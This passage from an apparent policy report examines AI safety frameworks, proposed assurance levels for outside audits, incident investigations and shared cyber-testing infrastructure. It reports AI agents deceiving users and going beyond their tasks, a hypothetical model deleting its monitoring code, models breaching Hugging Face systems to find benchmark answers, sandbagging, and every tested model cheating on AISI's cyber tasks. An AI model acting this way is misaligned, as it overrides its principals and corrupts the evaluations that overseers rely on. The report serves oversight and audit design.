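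### Thresholds that nobody can fail

The main objection to self-audits is that a developer that writes its own threshold can leave it vague, or move it when a model comes close. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much companies' safety frameworks commit them to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

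The researchers used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process, with each of these four areas counting for a quarter of the total. A framework scored nothing on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if its treatment was exemplary. A promise that a company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three areas and a second for governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

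Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that matched the best commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The researchers describe the standard as aspirational, and it seems very demanding for such a young industry, since no company earned the remaining 46 per cent of the marks.

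There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact scores. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and one of the study's authors, Siméon Campos, had also worked on the paper that supplied the criteria. More importantly, the researchers graded only documents, and a company might do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document that its framework had led people to expect.

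The study's finding about undefined terms holds even if the scores are imprecise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. Amazon's reference to "material" uplift has the same problem. In the invented trial described earlier, a model raised beginners' success rate from 10 to 25 per cent. A company could decide that 15 percentage points was not material and release the model, and nobody could show that it had broken its own policy.

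The law may even encourage this vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

### When the threshold moves

xAI provides the most awkward example for defenders of self-audits. In February 2025 it published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. In August xAI published the final framework, and the thresholds were gone. It had also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. A draft is not a promise, and the timing does not prove that Grok 4's results were the reason. Still, a critic of self-audits could hardly have invented a better case.

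Google DeepMind changed its cyber thresholds too. Version 2.0 of its framework had two, with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 replaced them with a single, less precise definition. The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its standards because another has done so. Again, the researchers found no clear explanation.

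Anthropic handled a larger change more openly. In February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not, and it published extensive reasons that outsiders could examine and dispute.

Developers can reasonably reply that thresholds have to change as people learn more. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any model had cyber abilities like Astra's, and probably didn't get everything right. Eleven days after announcing its preliminary finding about Astra, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to take better account of what future models could do and where they would operate. A fixed threshold can also put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards.

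So a change is not suspicious in itself. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the reason for each, which would at least give outsiders something to examine. But a company can nearly always think of a reason, so outsiders can learn more from when the company made the change, whether the new threshold is as precise as the old one, and whether the company still reports how its current model performs against the old threshold.

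Suppose a company's threshold is 10 percentage points of uplift and its newest model provides 15. The company might have good reason to raise the threshold to 20, perhaps because defenders have fixed most of the flaws that beginners were exploiting. It could publish that evidence, report that the model had crossed the old threshold, and apply the new one only to later models. Outsiders could then see what had changed and judge whether the evidence justified it. If the company instead replaced "10 percentage points" with "significant uplift" a week before the release, it would be retreating, whatever reason it gave.

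By this standard, the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind look like retreats, because both companies dropped specific terms without replacing them with anything equally specific. Anthropic's explanation made its decision easier to scrutinise, but the company still gave up a commitment. OpenAI did the opposite in August when it tightened its controls before it had proof that Astra had reached Critical. A good check on any revision of its framework will be whether Astra would still count as Critical under the new wording.

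## The case for outside audits against an external standard

A public log of threshold changes helps outsiders only if they can trust what the company writes in it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot earn that trust, and that independent auditors with access to confidential material should check developers' claims. The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every part of it. Some work at METR, Apollo Research or the product-testing company UL Solutions, which could expect more business if the proposal succeeded, but they also know better than most how little outsiders usually get to see.

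### Why publication is not enough

Some of the evidence for a safety claim has to stay secret because it would help attackers. So companies publish summaries, from which readers can rarely check how a company ran a test or whether it softened or left out bad results. Most readers would need an expert to interpret even the complete records.

A company that audits its own model also has a conflict of interest, because it is deciding whether the model is too dangerous to sell while trying to beat its rivals to market. Managers may press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. Even when everyone acts in good faith, people who have worked closely together on a model may stop voicing their doubts.

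Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to matter more over time. Testing the public product will reveal less, because companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers, as OpenAI did with the version of Astra for vetted defenders. Companies may also publish less about their safeguards as more criminals try to get around them.

At least one developer now accepts much of the case for outside audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions.

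### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation requires a standard written by someone other than the developer, although verification can start from the developer's own threshold. An internal audit function like the one Gomez and colleagues propose would not count, because Brundage and colleagues consider it too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself.

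The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still misjudge the overall danger. For example, an auditor who saw only the standard version of Astra would badly underestimate what the version for vetted defenders can do. A correct result can also go out of date when the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. And good filters on the public product provide little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights and run it unfiltered.

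Outside auditors need at least generous access to the model through its API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. To measure the model's full capabilities, they need versions without safeguards. Deeper audits require access to the weights and permission to train the model further, along with incident reports, meeting minutes, and staff interviews.

Each person with this access, or with a list of newly found zero-days, is another possible source of leaks, and auditors become targets for attackers. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents at METR in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

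Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks, monitored computers, work on the developer's premises, and dividing secrets among auditors so that few people see everything. These precautions are sensible but hard to reconcile with another of the paper's requirements, that the developer should not be able to watch the tests and prepare its next model for them. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that can keep each side's secrets from the other, might satisfy both. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use, so the objection is still unanswered for the largest models.

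### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether favourable or not, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor tests several versions of the model through the API, reads the model's written reasoning, and can switch off the filters. The auditor also runs its own private tests for dangerous abilities, reads the documents it receives, and interviews a few key staff. It takes most of what the company says on trust. The paper's example of a conclusion from a three-week audit at this level is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

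Such an audit should catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it may miss those that only skilled elicitation reveals. This is a serious weakness in cyber-offence, where a larger computing budget alone can turn failure into success. The paper counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Some outside reviews involve no testing. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's own report.

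An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's evaluations to confirm that they happened as described. It looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and checks that the model it tested is the one customers receive. It also reads release checklists and records of decisions, then asks staff whether the company works that way. The auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

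An AAL-3, or high assurance, audit lasts for years. The auditors can inspect the inner workings of every model, examine any system or decision, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track how the company uses its computing power, known as compute accounting, which makes a large training run hard to hide. Someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. It should expose most concealment, though it could still fail if someone had compromised the monitoring equipment.

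AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for readers who think the company might do anything to cheat. It borrows methods from arms control verification. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings and question staff at short notice. They rely on records that nobody can alter unnoticed, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. A completely new method of cheating might still get past them.

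Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. The last two dates look optimistic, because the same paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

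### One cyber claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company sets its threshold at 10 percentage points of uplift for beginners, and claims that its new model falls below it. In the company's trial, 10 of 100 beginners broke into a practice system without the model and 16 of 100 did so with it, an uplift of 6 points. The numbers are invented, but the two levels would require roughly these checks:

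| Question | AAL-1 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial happen as described? | The auditor reads the company's account and interviews key staff | Several teams check the account against tamper-evident records and repeat tests themselves |
| Did the company hide a worse result? | The auditor accepts a written assurance | The auditors search for unreported runs and offer rewards to whistleblowers |
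| Could a skilled tester get more out of the model? | The auditor runs its own cyber tests for a few weeks, with the filters off | The auditors keep testing, with full access to the weights |
| Will customers get the model that the company tested? | The auditor relies largely on the company's word | The auditors match the two models and monitor for changes |
| Does the company have a more dangerous model elsewhere? | The audit does not cover this | The auditors inspect all relevant models, computing hardware and sites |

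Even an auditor at the lowest level could find a serious problem here with simple arithmetic. With only 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about -3 to +15 points, so the trial has not shown that the uplift is below the 10-point threshold. An AAL-4 audit could establish that the company ran the trial honestly and reported every result, but it would not narrow the interval. Neither audit would show whether 10 points was a sensible threshold.

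The higher levels may also take longer than a developer wants to wait. OpenAI released Astra about a month after its preliminary finding, which might have been long enough for an AAL-1 audit but not for an AAL-2 audit starting from scratch. Short outside tests before a release are possible. For example, METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

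Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors need not repeat everything for each model. They could examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor for changes in between. An audit's conclusion would lapse automatically if the model or its safeguards changed materially. This would save a lot of time, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a release must wait for the auditor.

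### Who would do the work

The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. Money is probably not the main obstacle, at least for audits at the lowest level, AAL-1. If each of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded released a major model every 110 days, the interval that Gomez and colleagues use, there would be about 40 releases a year. Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so auditing every release would cost $12 million to $24 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, though it has many other uses for the money.

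People are harder to find. An AAL-2 audit costs perhaps $1 million or more and takes specialists in model testing, security and governance months to complete. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits would take them years. Even AISI, among the best-resourced bodies in the field, assessed fewer models between 2023 and 2025 than the 12 companies in this example would release in one year.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the problem is not a shortage of talent but the lack of a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. It says that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the large accounting firms already have much of the necessary expertise. But it also says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Demand for audits might draw some of those people out, but that would take time, and they might still own shares in the companies they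 were auditing.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and would let recent employees of that company work only on narrow technical questions. Large accounting firms could work with small specialist firms, and academics could train as auditors. An accreditation programme would certify people's skills, and people without accreditation could help with limited tasks.

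Requiring auditors to be independent makes the shortage worse. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. A firm that did only frontier audits would need at least seven equal clients to keep each one below 15 per cent. If each of the 12 companies hired a single auditor, only one firm could have that many. The paper suggests that AI may need a looser limit, or that audit firms could take on other work. Both are reasonable, but a looser limit weakens the safeguard, and the other option means relying on firms for which frontier AI is a sideline.

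The paper also recommends measuring how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. This is good advice, and it implies that nobody yet knows whether there are enough auditors even for AAL-2. A legal requirement introduced before there are enough auditors could easily lead to many shallow audits.

### Auditing without an agreed threshold

The proposal is weakest on the external standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, and that most existing rules only require a company to have a policy. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, whose third-party audits depend on prerequisites it does not state.

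One existing standard, AEF-1, covers how evaluators should work, including their independence and what they must disclose, but it does not define how much uplift is too much. California's legislature has passed a bill requiring the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Certification alone would not give auditors a threshold to apply.

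For now, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and check whether companies follow their own policies. This would be useful when a company has made a precise claim, but would achieve little with a framework like xAI's final one, which had dropped its specific thresholds. Verification might even encourage companies to be vague, as fines for breaking a framework might, unless auditors said which claims were too vague to check.

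If the standard named a fixed test, developers would train their models to pass it, and the test would soon be out of date. The paper therefore recommends fixing the goals and letting the methods change. It proposes a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body would write rules for audits, subject to government approval, and could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation.

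That could plausibly keep auditors honest, but someone must still decide how much help to attackers is acceptable. The paper mentions proposals in which governments set a maximum level of risk and private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it, but it doesn't endorse any of them. It makes a much stronger case for outside auditors than for any particular standard.

### Investigating after something goes wrong

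Investigators have less need of an agreed threshold after an incident, because everyone can see that something went wrong. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. METR responded by calling for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

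According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the models' reasoning developed, and whether the models tried to deceive anyone or worked together. METR then wants them to look for the cause. If particular training runs rewarded similar behaviour, for example, a fix that only blocks the latest escape route will probably not last.

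*If we had a misalignment warning shot* illustrates why the cause of a model's behaviour matters. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused and trying to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately evading oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protections.

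To distinguish such cases, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. This is much more access than an AAL-1 audit provides. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

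METR collected 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* classifies 25 of them as involving both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

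These figures do not show how often agents misbehave. METR picked 18 cases that looked interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect Anthropic's openness more than its models' behaviour. Companies privately supplied only two. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to help grade the cases' severity, and seven of the cases came from that model's own system card. The collection is good evidence that the problem extends well beyond one company, but METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

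METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, though on a smaller scale than it had proposed. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied what the models had done. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, according to the scope statement reposted by beSpacific (2026).

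OpenAI could also have refused to give outside investigators access. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that can bring in specialists such as METR.

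## What shared testing infrastructure would involve

Even an investigator who could demand documents would find that each company had built its own tests and kept its own kind of records. Supporters of shared infrastructure want to deal with this first. They think developers, auditors and governments should do much of their testing with the same tasks, software and rules for counting success, whoever makes the final judgement.

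Shared infrastructure would reduce duplicated work. According to the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Inspect Cyber* announcement, teams often rewrite the same set-up code for every new benchmark, which wastes time and makes results hard to reproduce. Shared tests would also help outsiders compare models. Meserole told Congress that Claude Mythos Preview had completed every task in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, and that GPT-5.5 had solved one of AISI's cyber ranges. These results came from different tests, so they don't show which model was more dangerous. AISI's results are more useful because it ran both models on the same range.

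### Why two developers' scores cannot be compared

Companies that use the same test also need to count success the same way. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems the same 110 vulnerabilities to find and exploit in 15 real web applications. Each system had three attempts at each application, each limited to 150 steps and two hours.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 16 per cent of the vulnerabilities in an average attempt, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 15 per cent. If a vulnerability counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, the figures rise to 28 and 26 per cent. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead under either rule. But if OpenAI had published the average for its model and Anthropic had published the higher figure for its own, Claude would have appeared to be far ahead, by 26 per cent to 16, even though both figures were accurate. If the companies had swapped rules,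 GPT-5.5 would have seemed nearly twice as good as Claude.

Hints make a similar difference. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 16 to 33 per cent when the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each contained. The higher score is a fair measure of how well the model exploits a weakness that someone has pointed out, while the lower score also depends on how well it finds weaknesses.

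Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. In a separate set of network tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 runs, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its score. Suppose a model refuses half its runs and succeeds in 30 per cent of the rest. It scores 30 per cent if the tester ignores refusals and 15 per cent if the tester counts them as failures. Ignoring refusals makes sense for estimating what the model can do, while counting them gives a better idea of what an ordinary customer would get.

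Two real developers would probably also differ in their tasks, tools and computing budgets. These differences alone could easily produce a ten-point gap between the scores in their safety documents.

### Tests and tools that already exist

AISI built Inspect Cyber, a free, open-source software package. A researcher describes an evaluation in one configuration file and the machines it needs in another. The package makes it easy to produce variants, for example with different prompts, and encourages researchers to check that each task is solvable. Before releasing it, AISI used it internally for several months for everything from simple challenges to ranges that imitate critical infrastructure.

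Inspect Cyber standardises how people write and run tests, but it doesn't set the tasks, the computing budget or the score at which a model is considered dangerous. Two teams that both use it can still produce results that aren't comparable.

AISI has not made its ranges similarly open. Liu and colleagues list "The Last Ones" as closed, so outsiders can read about the range and see how models performed but cannot repeat the test. Keeping the range closed helps keep its tasks out of training data, but it also means outsiders must trust AISI's account. That is easier than trusting a developer's account because AISI does not sell models.

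In a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, AISI thanks the security company for designing and building the ranges used in its study of multi-step attacks. SpecterOps sells similar environments to AI companies and governments. It offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, builds others to order, and hosts them for customers. The company says its scenarios come from attacks its experts have carried out for real clients, and that leading AI developers trust it as a neutral tester.

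These are a vendor's claims, and SpecterOps names no AI developer among its customers and gives no test results on the page. It also says that current models struggle with the long attacks its networks require, but this is out of date because the best models can now complete AISI's corporate range.

Irregular also sells testing, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says both OpenAI and Anthropic use its private evaluation suite. If so, two of the largest developers already share some infrastructure because they hired the same firm.

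*FrontierCyber* describes Irregular's more recent benchmark, which uses real phones, databases and other systems. For each challenge, Irregular fixes the system, the goal, and the model's starting access, tools and budget. The model can take any route, and succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that only a successful attack reveals. Irregular has published the design and some examples but not the full set of challenges, and it promised a fuller report on scoring and results. It says the benchmark can still distinguish between the strongest models. Its results for GPT-6 Astra support this, since Astra left well over half the challenges unsolved.

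Test results are harder to compare over time on real systems than on invented ones, because makers keep repairing real systems and researchers keep publishing their flaws. Irregular therefore records a dated snapshot of the whole benchmark for each evaluation. It warns that runs in June and September are not comparable even on the same snapshot, because a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September. By this rule, its comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra is sound only if Irregular tested both models at about the same time.

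AgentCyberRange is much more open. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China published its set-ups, software and complete dataset, so anyone can repeat their experiments. As well as the web applications, it contains eight ranges with 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys. Some ranges have antivirus software, traps for intruders, or an automated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. AISI's published tests still lacked active defenders. GPT-5.5 did best on the network tasks, with an average of 32 per cent, but models repeatedly set off the traps and left warnings in the logs.

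Publishing so much requires care. The dataset includes 18 flaws that were not publicly known when the researchers collected them, so they reported these to the software's developers and added them only after a disclosure process.

### Joint testing by governments

An international network of government institutes has already tried running tests together, as *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. AISI led the part on cybersecurity, and the EU AI Office and Australia joined it in running two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They used Cybench code that CAISI, the American centre, had published for others to use.

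The institutes started with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time, because they were more interested in testing methods than in these two models.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing one of the model's tools had no significant effect on success. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, clearly affected one model but not the other. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. The uncertainty in the results stopped shrinking after about five attempts.

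These settings would be a mistake as a general standard. Both models were weak by late-2026 standards, solving about a tenth of Cybench or less, and a token limit that was generous for them could easily hold back a newer model. Seah and colleagues suggest using quick trial runs to find suitable settings for each model before the full test. Developers could then agree on a common procedure for choosing settings, even if the settings differed between models.

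The institutes published a detailed report but called the models "Model E" and "Model F", so readers cannot check the results against other tests of the same models.

The exercise also raised the question of who controls a shared test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks, translated test data and helped to analyse the cyber results, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Participants in either role contribute useful work without being able to carry out the whole evaluation themselves.

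### What companies tell one another

Companies share warnings as well as tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page, its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in frontier models, threats to those models, and capabilities of concern. These capabilities include offensive cyber abilities, so a company could warn its competitors about a worrying test result before publishing it. All six current members take part. The public can read occasional updates and general guidance, but not the warnings.

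Information sharing under the agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes it from incident reporting, which typically goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong.

The arrangement also does not cover xAI or the Chinese developers, which are not members of the Forum. A badly configured test environment can cause serious trouble even when the model has no unusual weakness, but it does not clearly fit any of the three categories. Members may well discuss such faults anyway, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

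The existing projects differ widely in what they let outsiders see:

| Project | Who built it | Who can use it | What is public | What is private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Cyber | AISI | Anyone | Software, instructions and examples | The tests that users build with it, unless they publish them |
| AISI's ranges | AISI and SpecterOps | AISI | Descriptions and results | The ranges |
| Commercial ranges | SpecterOps | Paying customers | A general description | The scenarios and most customers' names |
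| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Irregular and the developers it works with | The design, some examples and some results | The full set of challenges |
| AgentCyberRange | Fudan University researchers | Anyone | Set-ups, software and dataset | New flaws, until the disclosure process ends |
| Joint testing exercise | Government institutes | The institutes taking part | The report and the benchmarks | The models' names |
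| Forum's information sharing | Frontier Model Forum and its members | The six members | The types of information covered | The information |

### What a common system would still need

Supporters of sharing have mostly argued for separate parts of a system and have said less about how the parts would fit together.

A shared system would need common tasks that are harder than most public ones. Meserole says many public cyber benchmarks are close to saturation, and he recommends new ones based on realistic threats. He also thinks no single benchmark can cover everything.

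NIST seems to agree with this last point. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft guidance helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Developers could combine the two approaches by sharing a core set of tasks and adding their own. Meta, for example, would still need separate tests for its fraud threshold.

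A common reporting format would be the easiest part to set up, and it would remove much of the confusion in the GPT-5.5 and Claude example. Each company would state which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and what tools, hints and computing budget the model had. It would also give the date, the number of attempts, and how it counted successes and treated refusals. Seah and colleagues recommend always including confidence intervals. There seems to be little reason to wait, since none of this requires a company to reveal a task or a dangerous technique.

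Someone would also have to store and protect the private test tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that hidden tasks under strict access controls stay useful for longer than fixed public ones.

 

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how the maintainers of a public collection of AI tests struggle to get results on private tasks, because researchers restrict access to them in many different ways. The maintainers want one trusted procedure that everyone can use.

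NIST (2026) launched something similar in July. Developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, in an isolated environment with common scoring. The first three tasks concern image analysis, so the programme does not yet cover cyber-offence.

Frontier cyber tests would be harder to protect in this way. If the tester sends the tasks to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them. If the developer sends the model to the tester, the tester has to protect some of the most valuable and dangerous files in the industry. In both cases, one side must trust the other, unless secure enclaves become practical for the largest models.

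The system would also need a way to report problems. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, June 2026) directs federal agencies to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to check newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could be a sensible place to report zero-days found in cyber tests. It would not cover failures of the tests themselves, so the industry would need to broaden the Forum's agreement or create a separate channel for reporting those.

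Shared testing infrastructure would also need funding. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund frontier tests as a public good, as they fund other scientific measurement, and should legally protect the testing bodies from the companies they assess. It also recommends that those bodies pay enough to attract expert evaluators. A single grant would not be enough, because cyber tests go out of date quickly.

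The Federation of American Scientists suggests using existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the executive order. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. But they would depend on the Defense Department, which funds them and whose National Security Agency sets the threshold.

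Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators need control over what they test, how they test it, what they publish and whether they can continue. Funding alone does not guarantee that control. An auditor who borrows a developer's computers may be free to design any test but lose the means to repeat it after an unwelcome result. A shared system would therefore need rules that stop suppliers of computers, money or models from withdrawing them because of unwelcome results.

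### Where sharing could go wrong

A shared test is much less useful once its answers leak. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's models were looking for solutions to a benchmark called ExploitGym when they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in July. A capable model may therefore search for the answers even if its developer has kept them out of its training data. Keeping tasks private reduces this risk, but if every company relies on the same private tasks, one leak spoils the test for all of them.

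Developers could also train their models to pass the common test, even without seeing the real tasks. Replacing the tasks regularly would help, but it would make this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. Testers could restore the comparison by running older models on the new tasks, if developers still made those models available.

National security limits what governments will share. Under the executive order, agencies may share results from the classified American test with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also allows, but does not require, developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

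CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reported in August that the White House had not disclosed the thresholds, methods or reporting procedures for the tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Secrecy makes it difficult for developers to train for the test. But a classified benchmark is a poor basis for a shared system, because auditors and foreign institutes that cannot see it cannot check the results or use the tasks.

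Competition law is a less obvious obstacle. Meserole has asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law. He did not say that the law forbids such exchanges, but uncertainty alone may make a company's lawyers cautious. The risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing to publish results in the same format seems fairly harmless. But if competitors agreed to withhold every model above a certain score, they would be jointly restricting what customers could buy, and a regulator might reasonably object. This is one argument for letting a public body set any common threshold.

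Finally, a fault in a shared test can affect everyone who uses it. A fault in one of Irregular's environments, for example, affected several of its customers. Even small mistakes can change results. In the joint exercise, the instructions for one Intercode task gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail.

The joint exercise suggests that a fault in shared testing infrastructure could affect some models more than others and change their ranking. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The search was crude, and a more capable model might have worked around the problems. Still, the faulty environment may have lowered one model's score much more than the other's, and an organisation without a separate test of its own would have had little chance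 of noticing.

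## How far a cyber score can be trusted, whoever runs the test

An outside tester has less reason than a developer to skew a cyber score, but many of the errors that spoil these scores have little to do with motive. A broken task distorts the score whoever runs it, and an honest auditor with too small a computing budget will underestimate a model just as badly as a developer who rushes the test.

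A cyber score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The developer may release the model without the protections it needs, whereas a score that is too high may lead the developer to restrict the model unnecessarily.

An outsider can run its own tests, or it can read the transcripts of the developer's tests, which record what the model wrote and did. The two jobs catch different errors:

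| Error | Usual effect on the score | Would an outside tester catch it? | Would an outside reader of transcripts catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited shortcuts | Too high | Only by reading its own transcripts | Usually |
| Leaked answers | Too high | Yes, with new private tasks | Yes, if the model looked them up during the test; probably not, if it learned them in training |
| Flawed tasks or software | Either | Yes, with different tasks; probably not, with the same ones | Often |
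| Weak elicitation | Too low | Yes, with enough time, skill and computing power | Only in part |
| Evaluation awareness | Uncertain | Probably not | Only if the model writes down its suspicion, and even then the effect is unclear |
| A test that does not match the threshold | None, but the conclusion is wrong | No | No |

### How often models take prohibited shortcuts

AISI defines "cheating" as taking a shortcut to a task's goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on the institute's own cyber tasks. All five attempted to cheat without being prompted to.

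GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) puts the number of runs at 475 per model, so GPT-5.4 would have cheated in about 67. Some models looked for published solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target or tried to get the answer from the test software. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks that the way a developer trains a model has a large influence.

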